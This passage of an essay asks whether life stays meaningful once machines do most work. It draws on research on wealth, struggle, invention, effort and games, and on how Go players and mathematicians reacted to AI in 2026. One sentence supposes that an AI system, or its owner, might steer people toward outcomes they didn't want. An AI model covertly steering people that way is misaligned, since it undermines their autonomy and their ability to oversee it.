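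Kuppens and Pollet are right that these results rule out the simple claim that money makes a person's life less meaningful. But the comparison between countries may be more relevant to step 3. Someone who becomes richer than their neighbours also gains status, and the status may be what adds meaning. If automation made everyone richer together, nobody would gain that status.

Even so, a comparison between countries can't show what would happen to one country as it grew richer. Sweden and Nigeria differ in religion, family size and history as well as income. Oishi and Diener said they wanted to follow countries over time. The Global Flourishing Study is meant to survey the same people for five years, but a change in a country's religion or family life can take generations.

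### Do people suffer from a lack of meaning?

Oishi and Diener found that richer countries had higher suicide rates, which they treat as evidence of suffering. The correlation was 0.28, so differences in wealth account for about 8 per cent of the variation in suicide rates between countries. They found almost no relationship between a country's suicide rate and its average life satisfaction, so satisfaction surveys could be missing serious suffering.

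This is weak evidence for a crisis of meaning. Some countries record suicides much more accurately than others, and religious countries, where suicide often carries a heavy stigma, may report fewer of them. Kuppens and Pollet also point out that the relationship reverses within countries, where people in poorer neighbourhoods and people with lower social status are more likely to kill themselves. If wealth led to suicide by taking away meaning, the richest parts of a city should have the highest suicide rates.

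Most people in rich countries don't seem distressed about meaning. They report high life satisfaction, and an analysis of 85 countries in the World Database of Happiness' *Correlational findings* found that people who thought about life's purpose more often were very slightly happier. Money may also make a lack of meaning easier to bear. *Financial Resources, Meaning and Happiness* (2022) argues that people with less money depend more on meaning for their happiness, because richer people can also buy pleasant experiences and pay others to do their chores.

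*Perceived meaning of life and satisfaction with life*, a review of earlier studies, reports that people who see more meaning in their lives are generally more satisfied with them. Too little meaning might make people unhappy, or unhappy people might see less meaning. Across countries, however, average meaning and average life satisfaction are negatively correlated (−0.33), and richer countries tend to have less meaning and more satisfaction. A lack of meaning may therefore trouble some people in rich countries without causing widespread distress.

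### Does the existential struggle come second?

Step 3 assumes that people deal with survival first and meaning afterwards. *First World Problems*, an essay published by the London School of Economics, explains why this might happen. A person worried about finding food, water and shelter has definite goals, while someone who can choose almost any way of life has to decide what is worth choosing. The essay reports that nearly three in five Americans say they are trying to "find themselves".

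Frankl's central example in *Man's Search for Meaning* was a concentration camp, where nobody had secured food or shelter. Two prisoners there had talked of suicide because they expected nothing more from life. Frankl helped one see a reason to live in the child waiting for him abroad, and the other, a scientist, in the series of books he had yet to finish. Hicks and King (2009) describe Etty Hillesum, a Dutch Jewish woman who helped others prepare for internment in a transit camp. She took on this work reluctantly but came to see it as meaningful. She kept a diary until the Nazis interned her too, and they killed her at Auschwitz when she was 29.

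Frankl later cited the camps against Maslow, arguing that the need for meaning may become more urgent when people can't meet their basic needs, as it often does on a deathbed. But his own memoir gives Maslow some support. He wrote that starvation made food the main subject of most prisoners' thoughts and conversation, and that they lost interest in almost everything cultural except politics and religion. He and Hillesum were also unusually reflective and had been well educated before the war. Their cases show that people can ask what life is for in terrible conditions, but they don't show how many people do.

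A defender of step 3 could therefore reply that people can ask about meaning without being secure, but security gives more of them time to do so. This is more plausible than a strict sequence, since a mother who works two jobs and cooks for four children may not have an hour a week to think about her life.

But lack of time can't be the main obstacle. Voxdash's *How often do you think about the meaning and purpose of life* shows that in the World Values Survey of 1995–98, about 82 per cent of people said they thought about this sometimes or often, and only 4 per cent said never. Many of the 82 per cent were busy and far from rich. And the unemployed Germans who had whole days free spent much more of the extra time on television than on self-examination.

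Security may matter more because it removes a purpose that people didn't have to look for. The mother with two jobs knows why she gets up in the morning, and a guaranteed income would take away part of that reason, though she would still have her children. In the Pew Research Center survey of 17 rich countries, people in 14 of them mentioned family as a source of meaning more often than anything else. Far fewer mentioned religion, including 15 per cent of Americans and no more than 1 per cent of people in France, Sweden or Japan. Family may not replace the lost purpose for everyone, however, since Oishi and Diener found that people in richer countries also have fewer children.

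## Does progress depend on struggle?

Step 4 of the argument says that struggle has driven human progress, so people should move their effort from the economic struggle to the existential one. But "struggle" can mean several things. A farmer whose well is drying up struggles because he needs water. The mathematician Andrew Wiles spent seven years proving Fermat's last theorem, an extremely difficult problem that had fascinated him since he was ten. His professor's salary would have supported him even if he hadn't worked on it. If progress depends on need, ending the economic struggle could stop it. If it depends on difficulty or curiosity, people with secure incomes might achieve more than their ancestors did.

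### Toynbee's challenges

The historian Arnold Toynbee made an ambitious case for struggle in *A Study of History* (1934–1961). He compared more than twenty civilisations and argued that they arose when people responded to a challenge, such as poor land or hostile neighbours. He thought a society stagnated if the challenge was too weak and was crushed if it was too severe. For example, he thought the Norse achieved more in Iceland than in Norway because life in Iceland was harder, while Greenland was so harsh that their settlements died out. In his account, a creative minority finds the answer to each challenge and everyone else copies it, and the civilisation keeps growing as long as each answer leads to a new challenge that it can also meet.

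Toynbee also came close to the recommendation in step 4. He thought that as a civilisation grows, its challenges come less from nature and foreign enemies and more from its inner life. On this view, a society that has learned to feed itself should expect its next problems to be moral and spiritual.

Toynbee's theory is weak because he had no way to measure a challenge before he knew the result. He could call a challenge about right if a settlement thrived and too strong if it failed, so almost any history would fit. The Dutch historian Pieter Geyl accused him of selecting the examples that suited him. In *The Rise of the West* (1963), William McNeill argued instead that the main force behind historical change is contact with foreigners who have different skills and ideas. A people can make progress this way without having to struggle for it, for example by copying its neighbours' alphabet.

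### Does scarcity produce inventions?

Economists have a narrower, testable theory. In 1932 John Hicks argued that when something becomes expensive relative to other things, firms have a reason to invent ways to use less of it. The economist Walker Hanlon tested a related idea using the American Civil War, which cut Britain off from most of its cotton. Mills turned to Indian cotton, which was dirtier and harder to prepare for spinning, and inventors responded with a burst of patents for machines to clean and process it.

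This is good evidence that a shortage affects what inventors work on. It's weaker evidence that hardship makes people inventive, because the people who suffered most from the shortage were probably not the ones who solved it. Hundreds of thousands of Lancashire mill workers lost their jobs or had their hours cut, and had to rely on relief. Taking out a patent cost £25, around half a year's wages for many of them.

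Scarcity in the economic sense can even mean that workers are doing well. The historian Robert Allen argues that Britain industrialised first because its wages were high and its coal was cheap. Labour was scarce, so employers had to pay well for it, and a machine that replaced spinners saved an English employer more money than it would have saved a French or Indian one. If Allen is right, the Industrial Revolution would have been less likely if workers had been poorer.

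### The last man

Friedrich Nietzsche feared what people would become if they succeeded in making life comfortable. In *Thus Spoke Zarathustra* (1883), the prophet Zarathustra warns a crowd about the "last man", who wants warmth, health and small pleasures, and takes no risks. He still works, because work is entertainment, but he makes sure it doesn't tire him. Zarathustra means the description as an insult, but the crowd shouts that it wants to be like the last man.

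In *The End of History and the Last Man* (1992), the political scientist Francis Fukuyama argued that liberal democracy might be the final form of government because it satisfies people's desire for recognition as equals. But some people also want others to recognise them as superior, and a peaceful, prosperous society gives them fewer chances to prove that they are. Fukuyama worried that if they had no just cause left to fight for, they would fight against peace and democracy out of boredom and "struggle for the sake of struggle". He also described safer outlets for the same ambition, including business, science, sport and mountaineering.

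Nietzsche's last man is too contented to cause trouble, whereas Fukuyama worries that bored citizens will cause it. Neither fear has much support as an explanation of invention. Some economists think innovation in rich countries has slowed, but people there haven't stopped trying. Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues estimated that keeping up the pace of improvement in computer chips took 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s. They concluded that new ideas were becoming harder to find, which is a different problem from people becoming too comfortable to look for them.

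### Calhoun's mice

People who think comfort destroys societies often cite a colony of mice. In July 1968 John Calhoun, a researcher at the US National Institute of Mental Health, put four pairs of mice into a pen 2.57 metres square. He gave them food, water and nesting material, kept out predators and took precautions against disease. After the first litters arrived, the population doubled about every 55 days until it reached 620. Growth then slowed, stopping on day 560 at about 2,200 mice. None of the young born after day 600 survived, and by June 1972 only 122 ageing mice were left.

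Calhoun's *Death Squared* describes a breakdown in behaviour long before the colony died out. Mothers wounded or abandoned their young. Some males, whom he called the "beautiful ones", never fought or mated and spent their time eating, sleeping and grooming. These males easily call to mind the last man, and the magazine Distillations notes that the colony still fascinates people as a gloomy metaphor for human society.

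The mice had enough food for 9,500 and enough shelter for 3,840, and even when the population peaked, a fifth of the nest sites were usually empty. In the wild, young mice that can't find a place in the group leave, but Calhoun built the walls to stop them. At the peak there were about 330 mice for every square metre of floor, although they could also climb part of the way up the walls.

Calhoun's own explanation depends on this confinement:

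1. More young mice survived than the colony had social roles for, and they couldn't leave.
2. The males that failed to win a role withdrew and gathered in the middle of the floor, where they attacked one another.
3. The dominant males had so many rivals to drive off that they gradually stopped defending their territory.
4. Nursing mothers had to defend their own nests, became aggressive, and drove out their young too early.
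5. Those young mice grew up without normal bonds, in a crowd that kept interrupting them, and never learned to court or raise a litter.

Abundance contributed to the first step by keeping more of the young alive. Nothing in the account indicates that mice need hunger or danger to behave normally. To show that abundance was to blame, Calhoun would have needed a second colony with just as much food and somewhere else for the mice to go.

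Ramsden and Adams (2009), in *Escaping the Laboratory*, describe a comparison from Calhoun's earlier work that points to crowding as the cause of harm. In severely overcrowded pens, infant mortality could reach 96 per cent where the animals had become used to eating in a crowd. When Calhoun changed the feeding arrangements so that the animals met less often, without reducing their food, mortality was lower, though still about 80 per cent.

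Calhoun's results with mice don't transfer well to people either. Some studies of human crowding linked it to social problems, others found no link, and a few found fewer problems in denser places. Calhoun encouraged the comparison between mice and people, but Ramsden and Adams report that he was more hopeful than the people who popularised his work. He spent his later career designing pens in which rodents could cooperate and cope with greater density.

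The experiment also happened only once. Gwizdałła and Duś (2026) tried to recreate it on a computer in *The Calhoun Experiment Study by Means of Agent-Based Modeling*, but found that Calhoun had left out much of the numerical data they needed. When they ran their model of the growth phase repeatedly with the same settings, the population varied widely, and in some runs it died out. They concluded that Calhoun's result might be a very particular case. Scientists who discussed the original paper suggested other causes, including poor sanitation.

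The closest parallel to Calhoun's mouse colony in the debate about AI may be young people who can't get a first job. The colony's young mice had enough to eat but found every role already taken. The comparison is only suggestive, since people can create new roles in a way that mice can't.

### Leisure and the lost inventors

The philosopher Bertrand Russell thought civilisation owed more to leisure than to hardship. In his essay *In Praise of Idleness* (1932), he wrote that the leisure class had cultivated the arts, discovered the sciences and written the books, and that without it "mankind would never have emerged from barbarism". He didn't admire the arrangement, which depended on other people's labour. He also thought it extremely wasteful, because for every Darwin it produced tens of thousands of country gentlemen who never thought of anything cleverer than fox-hunting. Russell proposed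 a four-hour working day for everyone, and expected at least one per cent of people to use the free time for something of public importance.

Russell's history has a flaw, because for most of the past the leisured were also almost the only educated people. Their achievements show that someone can do great work without needing money, but not that leisure caused it. Charles Darwin's private fortune freed him from need, but he still worked hard on a difficult problem he cared about, spending eight years dissecting barnacles.

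*Who becomes an inventor in America?* (Bell, Chetty and colleagues, 2017) linked patent records to tax records for 1.2 million American inventors and, for the younger ones, to their parents' incomes. About eight in every thousand children from the richest 1 per cent of families became inventors, compared with fewer than one in a thousand from families with below-median incomes. The rich children were therefore about ten times as likely to become inventors.

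To test whether rich children invent more because they have more talent, Bell and colleagues looked at maths scores from New York City schools, taken when the children were about eight. The scores explained relatively little of the gap between rich and poor children. Children's surroundings mattered a great deal. Those who grew up among inventors were more likely to become inventors themselves, and in the same field, such as medical devices. Girls became more likely to invent in a field if women around them did so, but not if only men did. These specific effects fit better with role models and contacts than with good schools, which should help with every kind of invention.

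Bell and colleagues found that people from poor families are as under-represented among the inventors with the most influential patents as they are among inventors overall. If hardship produced fewer but better inventors, because only the most determined got through, people from poor families should make up a larger share of that top group. Bell and colleagues call people who might have made important discoveries in better circumstances "lost Einsteins".

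The study doesn't isolate the effect of hardship, since poor children also tend to have worse schools and fewer contacts. If poverty does make some of them more determined, the effect is far too small to make up for its disadvantages. Patents also leave out many kinds of achievement, such as novels and political movements, so the result is about invention and may not hold for the rest of what Toynbee called civilisation.

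Need might still spur adults, even if it holds children back. A French reform gives some evidence. Before 2002, unemployed people who started a business risked losing their benefits. The reform let them keep their entitlement in case the business failed, and use benefits to top up a low income while it got going. The economists Johan Hombert, Antoinette Schoar, David Sraer and David Thesmar compared industries where new firms usually start very small, which the reform should affect most, with industries where they start larger. The safety net led to significantly more new firms. These firms began smaller than earlier ones but survived and grew at similar rates, so the extra founders don't seem to have been less serious.

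The reform did less for employment, because jobs at the new firms, though more productive, mostly replaced jobs at existing firms. It also protected people against failure but didn't give them a comfortable income for life, so it can't show what they would do with one. Still, the new founders had apparently wanted to start a business already but held back for fear of losing their benefits.

### Need, difficulty and curiosity

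Need seems to be better at directing effort than at producing discoveries. The need to treat wounded soldiers in the First World War did not lead anyone to discover penicillin. Alexander Fleming discovered it by accident in 1928, when he noticed that a mould was killing his bacteria. During the Second World War, the need to treat wounded soldiers persuaded governments and companies to work out how to make the drug in bulk. Without that war, many patients would probably have waited longer for it.

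Henry Sauermann and Wesley Cohen asked more than 1,700 American scientists and engineers with doctorates who worked in industry how much they cared about different aspects of a job, and compared the answers with how many patents they had applied for. Those who cared most about intellectual challenge applied for more, even after the researchers accounted for hours worked. People who cared about money also applied for more, while those who cared most about job security tended to apply for fewer.

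This survey and the evidence on inventors' childhoods together suggest that difficult problems and an interest in solving them matter more to invention than being short of money. People also need enough education to understand the problem and enough security to risk failing at it. The survey can't show that a love of challenge causes invention, since people who are good at inventing may come to enjoy it. It also can't separate difficulty from curiosity, because "intellectual challenge" involves both.

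The historical half of step 4 is therefore partly right. Most progress has required hard effort, but there is little evidence that people have to be poor or frightened to make it. There is even less evidence that progress depends on the existential struggle. An engineer can usually tell whether a new pump works, and others can then copy it, but someone who spends ten years working out what their life is for may have nothing that others can use.

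### When machines solve the problems

Until recently, solving a hard problem required a person to struggle with it. In mathematics that is quickly ceasing to be true. Binder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often mathematicians mention them in the titles and abstracts of their papers. Of the 100 most discussed, 32 were solved in the six months to December 2026, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a whole year was four. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used the company's internal models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that mathematicians had failed to prove since 1859.

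The AI results among the top 300 problems went beyond those that suit a computer search. A fifth were explicit counterexamples, where a single case refutes a conjecture, compared with a quarter of what people solved over the past decade.

The solutions are also cheap. For nine problems with usable data, Binder estimated that the computing cost of a successful solution averaged $110, excluding a few much more expensive ones, such as the Navier–Stokes problem at $2.7 million. A mathematician would need at least four or five months for a typical problem on the list, which would cost about $37,000 at $100,000 a year.

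That comparison ignores the machines' failures. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 open problems and released results on 372 of them, of which 63 per cent were full solutions, or about one full solution for every seventeen problems attempted. If each attempt cost $110, a solution would cost about $1,900 with the failures included. At $1,000 an attempt, the top of the paper's rough range, it would cost $17,000, still less than half of what the mathematician costs. Mathematicians also spend years on failed attempts, and nobody has added up what those years cost.

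Success also depends on which problems AI systems attempt. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, chose 68 open problems for their interest and difficulty and gave five AI models $300 to spend on each. GPT-6 Astra solved 3 per cent, and the other four solved none. Mathematicians still have plenty to do for now, but AI is improving quickly. In mid-2025, its most impressive result in mathematics was matching the world's best high-school students.

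This doesn't mean that human struggle was unnecessary in the past, since mathematicians posed these problems and spent centuries developing the ideas that the models learned from. Mathematics is also unusually easy to automate because a computer can check a proof, while a new drug still has to be tested in people. Still, these results suggest that the next discovery in mathematics may not need a person to struggle for it, and that the same could become true in other fields.

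If progress depends on struggle, people have a reason to struggle for the sake of the results, but most will lose that reason once machines can get the same results sooner and for less. A person who then insists on doing the work by hand slows progress down. With some problems, that would be cruel. A cancer patient wants a cure this year and wouldn't agree to wait until 2050 so that human researchers could have the satisfaction of finding it.

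Teslo argues that cures for disease would not be worth having if getting them made most people's lives permanently obsolete. Many patients would disagree, and nobody has shown that cures require this. But she is right that people can care about taking part in progress as well as about its results, and a cure found by a machine would give them only the results.

Society would still have some use for human effort. People would have to decide which problems are worth solving, and enough of them would need to understand the answers to notice when a machine or its owner was steering them toward outcomes they didn't want. That could give many people difficult work, but probably not all. For everyone else, the case for struggle would have to depend on how it benefits the person struggling.

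## Can a life be meaningful when machines do everything better?

After visiting a summer resort on Chautauqua Lake in New York State, the psychologist William James came to think that struggle is good for people. The resort offered lectures, sports, a choir of seven hundred and fountains of soda water, and it had no poverty, crime or police. James went for a day and stayed a week, but was surprised to feel relieved when he left. In *What Makes a Life Significant* (1899), he complained that the place was too tame because nobody there risked anything or had anything left to overcome.

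Later, from a train, he saw a workman high on the iron frame of a building, and realised that ordinary labourers showed the courage he had missed at the resort. But he thought that a labourer who toils only for his wages leads a barren life. He concluded that a life becomes significant when someone has an ideal and the courage and endurance to pursue it, so difficulty alone isn't enough.

James describes his own reaction and doesn't say he asked the other guests whether they were bored. Many of them were presumably on holiday and would soon go back to their ordinary struggles.

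### Why people value effort

Psychologists have since found some support for James. People usually try to avoid effort, but *The Effort Paradox* (Inzlicht, Shenhav and Olivola, 2018) argues that they also value it. People sometimes choose an activity, such as climbing a mountain or running an ultramarathon, because it is hard. They also value a result more when they have worked for it.

Michael Norton, Daniel Mochon and Dan Ariely used origami to show that people value things more when they have made them themselves. They had people fold paper cranes and frogs, then asked how much they would pay to keep their own. The folders bid 23 cents on average. Other people bid only 5 cents for the same amateur origami, and 27 cents for origami that experts had folded. In another experiment, participants assembled a plain IKEA storage box, but the researchers stopped half of them before the last steps.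 People who finished their box bid $1.46 for it, while those who had to stop bid 59 cents.

Effort therefore seemed to add value mainly when it led to a finished product. People may also have partly misjudged that value, because those who folded origami expected others to admire it as much as they did. The amount someone bids for an origami frog is also weak evidence about what makes a life meaningful.

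People seem to feel similarly about their own writing. Zohar, Bloom and Inzlicht (2026), in *Against frictionless AI*, report that people find prose more meaningful when they write it themselves than when ChatGPT helps. They also want as much money for their own mediocre prose as for the more polished AI version. Making a pointless task harder can make it feel more purposeful, though too much difficulty has the opposite effect. Zohar and colleagues accept that washing machines improved people's lives, but argue that AI is different because it removes useful difficulty as well as drudgery. Which difficulties are useful depends on the person. Someone who hates writing may find a cover letter as tedious as laundry, and a keen cook may prefer to chop the onions by hand.

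*Modeling Dynamic Allocation of Effort in a Sequential Task Using Discounting Models* found that a quarter of participants in a number-sorting experiment kept choosing effort when it brought no extra money. Participants said that the sorting was interesting, that they didn't want to sit and wait, or that they wanted to stay in practice. They may have valued having something to do more than the effort itself.

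Hard work can also be unpleasant. In an experiment in *Deriving Mental Energy From Task Completion*, people who did the hardest version of a task rated their mood lower on average than those who did the easiest (4.45 versus 4.99), and they felt less competent.

*Effortful leisure is a source of meaning in everyday life* (Campbell, Depow and colleagues, 2025) reports five studies, with 2,569 participants, on whether demanding hobbies could make up for people spending less time at work. According to an article on the Lifeboat Foundation's website, people found activities such as Sudoku more meaningful than watching videos on social media, and could enjoy them just as much. In the first study of an earlier version of the paper, however, people enjoyed the effortful activities less. An evening of cello practice might therefore make a person's life feel more meaningful but their mood slightly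 worse.

Not everyone would benefit equally. *Meaningfulness of Effort*, which studied 3,323 people, found that the tendency to find meaning in hard work is a stable trait, closely linked to being industrious. Santos, who teaches a course on the psychology of the good life, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that effortful activities often make people happier than being idle, but that people tend to choose the easier option. The newspaper also describes a study of how 15,000 Americans used their time, in which television and films took up about 70 per cent of their relaxation and leisure.

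Another explanation for why people seem to both avoid effort and seek it out is that they mainly avoid unnecessary or wasted effort, not effort itself. *Interest and effort in learning and performance* reports evidence for this. A woman who has climbed all day may be happily exhausted at the top, but much less happy if she learns she climbed the wrong mountain. If this explanation is right, AI could discourage people from trying hard things just by making their effort seem wasted.

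### Achievement and the achievement gap

Whether effort is wasted depends on what it is for. In *Achievement* (2015), the philosopher Gwen Bradford defines an achievement as a difficult process that competently causes a product. A process is difficult if it takes enough effort from the person doing it, and they cause the product competently if they understand well enough how their actions bring it about. A chemist who mixes liquids at random all night and happens to make a new drug has worked hard but succeeded mostly by luck.

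Bradford thinks achievements are valuable partly because they exercise a person's will and reason, so the product doesn't have to be useful. Someone who climbs a mountain has achieved something even if the climb is of no use to anyone. A valuable product, such as a cure, makes the achievement more valuable.

AI can reduce both the difficulty of a person's work and the role their competence plays in the result. Suppose a radiologist used to find tumours herself, but software now finds them and she approves its reports. Her work is easier, and if she can't check the software's reasoning, the diagnosis no longer depends on her competence. Her patients may do better, but she has less to be proud of. In 2021 the philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm named this the achievement gap, the loss of chances to achieve something valuable when machines do the difficult and important part. They described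 it as the reverse of a responsibility gap, in which a machine causes harm and nobody deserves the blame.

Daniel Tigard replied that automation does threaten achievement at work, but that this isn't a gap in responsibility. If the software did the hard part, the radiologist hasn't been denied any praise she earned. Tigard's correction is fair, though it wouldn't comfort her.

A more hopeful reply is that people could use AI to attempt harder things. An architect who no longer has to draw every staircase might design a whole district. This works only while the architect's contribution is still difficult and still improves the design.

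One could also argue that sincerely trying to do good gives a life meaning, even if the attempt fails. Scripter reports that other philosophers have replied by describing "striving gaps", in which automation makes the effort less valuable as well as the result. It would be hard for someone to put her heart into developing a treatment in her garage if the pharmacy already sold a better one.

But a better machine doesn't make a person's achievement worthless. Bradford defines difficulty by how much effort the person has to make, not by whether a machine could do the task easily. Climbers who walk up a mountain still achieve something when a cable car takes tourists to the top. The machine does remove the need for the person's effort, as it did for the hospital translator in Gans's example. The achievement gap is therefore mainly a shortage of *useful* achievements, and people could still have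 as many others as they liked.

### Golf and the utopia of games

Walking up a mountain that has a cable car is close to playing a game, which the philosopher Bernard Suits described in *The Grasshopper* (1978) as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". Golf illustrates the four parts of his full definition.

| Suits's term | What it means | In golf |
|---|---|---|
| Prelusory goal | A result that someone could achieve without playing the game | The ball is in the hole |
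| Lusory means | The ways of achieving it that the rules allow | Hitting the ball with a club |
| Constitutive rules | Rules that forbid easier ways | Players may not carry the ball to the hole and drop it in |
| Lusory attitude | Accepting the rules because they make the game possible | The golfer uses a club because she wants to play golf |

Games are one way to avoid the problem of wasted effort. A robot that could put a ball in every hole would be no use to a golfer, because she wants to get the ball there herself with a club.

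Suits imagined a utopia where machines supply every good and all the scientific questions have answers. He argued that people there would have nothing left to do but play games. One of his characters wants to build houses, although anyone can have a house by wishing for it. Another wants to do science, although computers already hold the answers. Suits says they may, but their carpentry and science would then be games. He also foresaw that people might decide a life of mere games was hardly worth living, and start telling themselves that handmade houses were better and that scientists needed to solve the old problems again.

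Critics complain that games lack stakes. Danaher recommended a utopia of games in *Automation and Utopia* (2019), but accepted that its activities would be trivial, since nobody's survival would depend on them and they would add little of value to the world. He thought people could still use them to develop skill, courage, generosity and fair play.

Games do have some stakes. A goalkeeper who lets in a penalty in the last minute disappoints ten teammates and a crowd, and may think about it for years. But James's resort had plenty of sport, and he still found it tame. Games would probably suit people who enjoy the difficulty of their work better than people who care about whom it helps. A programmer who loves puzzles could switch to chess, but chess couldn't replace nursing for someone who wants to relieve pain.

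### When leisure no longer needs effort

Even in a life of games, people would have to practise to play well and exercise to stay fit. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would be left if technology removed the need for such effort too. In what he calls shallow redundancy, machines do all the paid work, but the rest of life still takes effort. In deep redundancy, people don't need to make an effort in the rest of life either. A drug keeps them fit without exercise, a device puts a foreign language straight into the brain, and a robot brings up children better than their parents could. People can also change their own minds at will, so nobody has to feel bored.

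Bostrom offers a five-part answer:

1. People could feel intense pleasure all the time.
2. Their experiences could also have what he calls texture, so that they take pleasure in beauty or understanding and not in nothing in particular.
3. They could be active for the sake of the activity itself, without needing the result.
4. They could adopt artificial purposes, which are goals that require their own effort, as in a game.
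5. They could have purposes that come from their culture and relationships and that nobody else can carry out for them.

The first two parts require no effort, so they would satisfy someone who thinks a good life is a pleasant one, but not James. The fourth repeats Suits's answer and has the same weakness. The fifth is the strongest, because it includes needs that a machine can't meet by being more capable. For example, a man who promised his dying father he would sing at the funeral can't keep that promise by having a robot sing instead, even if the robot has a better voice.

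Deep redundancy would require technology nobody has, so it matters less for the next few decades than the loss of paid work. But milder versions already exist. Weight-loss injections do some of what dieting used to do, and it would be odd for a patient to refuse them just to keep the challenge.

### A life built on relationships

People in the AI industry also point to relationships. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that meaning comes mostly from human connection, not economic labour. Amodei adds that most people aren't the best in the world at anything and don't seem to mind. Alex Imas, an economist who now works at Google DeepMind, expects jobs to move into a "relational sector", where customers pay partly to be served by a human. Both work for companies that would benefit if the public found this reassuring. But people in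 the Pew survey mentioned family more often than work as a source of meaning, which supports part of their case.

Clara Collier (2026), in *After Work, We'll Have Each Other*, thinks this forecast may come true and doesn't welcome it. She looked at three groups of people who didn't get their sense of worth from a job:

- The duc de Saint-Simon, a courtier of Louis XIV, filled his memoirs with quarrels about rank, such as who could wear a certain hat in front of a duke. At court, people went to the theatre to see who else was there.
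- Rich women in an American Midwestern city in the early 1980s spent much of their time raising money for operas and hospitals. One of them said that what satisfied her was the "illusion of being useful".
- Working-class Italian Americans in Boston's West End in the 1950s had jobs but didn't think much about them. They spent most evenings with the same relatives and childhood friends, and bullied boys who did too well at school.

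Collier found that all three groups were hard to join and put a lot of effort into policing members' behavior. She argues that when people get respect from belonging to a group, anything one member does reflects on the others, so they watch one another closely. Work offers a more impersonal kind of respect, which a waitress can earn by being good at her job even if her family is poor and she is new in town. Collier also borrows Adam Smith's argument that people could choose friends they liked once they no longer needed them to survive.

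Collier's examples don't show that a lack of work caused the narrowness. Saint-Simon lived under an absolute monarch, the Midwestern women were protecting their families' position, and the West Enders were poor, distrusted outsiders and worked for a living. Collier also notes that people who wanted a different life had left the West End. Smith's argument could favour a post-work society, because someone with a guaranteed income would depend less on relatives than the West Enders did. Collier replies that relying on other people for one's whole identity is also a kind of dependence. This is plausible, and that dependence would be hardest on people who don't fit in where they were born.

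### Why meaning is hard to move

Someone who has spent thirty years in a career may not be able to replace it with games and friendships, even if those can make a life meaningful. Scripter argues this against philosophers who think people can simply find meaning outside work. He grants that work doesn't have to be central to a meaningful life. But he argues that meaning is "thick", in that it comes from commitments built up over many years, and that it is embedded in a society with its own ideas about what makes someone respectable.

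Scripter gives the example of lorry drivers who love life on the road and think of themselves as truckers. If self-driving lorries replaced them within a few years, each driver would suffer what Scripter calls a "meaning whack", the sudden loss of a source of meaning. The job itself would also disappear, which Scripter calls a "meaning wipe", so the driver couldn't become a trucker somewhere else. Other activities might be just as worthwhile but inaccessible. A graphic designer who loses her job has time for music, but she may have no training in it and no wish to learn. A basic income would pay her rent but wouldn't solve this problem.

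The generation that lives through the transition would therefore bear most of the loss. People born after it may have no careers to miss, but the designer's neighbours still ask her what she does for a living.

Scripter shows that something is lost, but not how much or for how long. He accepts that people can build new identities, and most of the retirees Mo Wang followed adjusted well. But those retirees had years to prepare, and nobody thought less of them for stopping work. The size of the loss also depends on how many people are like the truckers. In Jacobs's survey, only one worker in five refused to leave their job for 120 per cent of their pay.

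### Go and chess players after AI

Professional Go players found out suddenly that a machine was better than they were. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in history, by four games to one. Lee retired in November 2019, aged 36. He told the South Korean news agency Yonhap that even if he became number one, there was "an entity that cannot be defeated". He had also fallen out with his country's Go association, so AI may not have been his only reason. He has since lectured about AI and designed board games.

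Most other professionals carried on, and their play improved. Minkyu Shin and his colleagues studied 5.8 million moves from professional games between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman Go program to estimate each player's chance of winning after the move they made and after the program's preferred move. They then scored each decision roughly as follows:

Quality = 100 − (chance of winning after the program's move − chance of winning after the player's move)

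A player's decision scored 97 if her move gave her a 52 per cent chance of winning and the program's move would have given her 55 per cent. Scores rose significantly after superhuman programs appeared. Players also made more moves that nobody had played before, and these tended to be better than earlier new moves.

This is good evidence that being surpassed doesn't have to make people worse at something or less inventive. Some of the improvement may come from copying the programs. The study also measured how well people played, not whether they still found it meaningful. For Lee, meaning depended on being the best, but a player ranked fortieth before AlphaGo didn't have that status to lose.

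Chess has survived for much longer. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and by the end of 2022 Chess.com had more than 100 million registered members. Chess sites ban players who use a computer's help during a game. Some top players also compete in a version that shuffles the pieces at the start, so that opponents can't rely on openings they memorised with a computer. This restores an obstacle that machines had removed, much as Suits's theory would predict.

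But chess was already a game. Nobody needed Kasparov's moves for anything outside chess, and spectators pay to watch people compete, so a stronger machine didn't make the players redundant.

### What mathematicians say

Mathematicians' situation is closer to that of other workers, because universities and governments pay them partly for results. AI has now solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. At the International Congress of Mathematicians in July 2026, Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, said that AI had created "a crisis in our mathematical values and practices". *The summer AI ate math* (Howlett, 2026) reports that Tao urged his colleagues to ask why they do mathematics. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson no longer expects anyone to need him to prove a theorem, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026).

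*Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, mostly in September. About 70 per cent said that over the previous couple of months they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics. The survey spread through mailing lists and group chats, so people who were upset may have been more likely to answer. Almost all respondents replied before OpenAI released solutions to more than 700 further problems on 6 October.

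The 70 per cent figure can't show how many of them had lost their sense of meaning, because many were worried about jobs. One pointed out that a university could buy $2,000 worth of AI use instead of paying a postdoctoral researcher $40,000 a year. Their written comments are more useful here, and they describe several different losses:

- One respondent worried that AI had cheapened papers that had taken countless hours to write, because it could probably now produce many of them at the first attempt.
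- Another had used AI to answer several research questions and was excited by the solutions, but missed the fun of really struggling with a problem.
- A third compared an AI proof to a bridge between two mountains. They could walk across it and trust every plank, but had never explored the valley below and didn't know why the bridge had to be there.

The person whose papers were devalued has lost much the same thing as Gans's translator, except that the loss extends to past work. The other two could in principle avoid their losses by working without AI, but many mathematicians find this hard. Avigad (2026), in *What is mathematics now, and what should it be?*, writes that mathematicians are driven by the chance to get lost in a problem, and that it's difficult to find the motivation when ChatGPT can give the answer in seconds. Several survey respondents also said they had to use AI to keep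 up with people who did. Unlike chess, mathematics has no rule to stop competitors from getting a machine's help.

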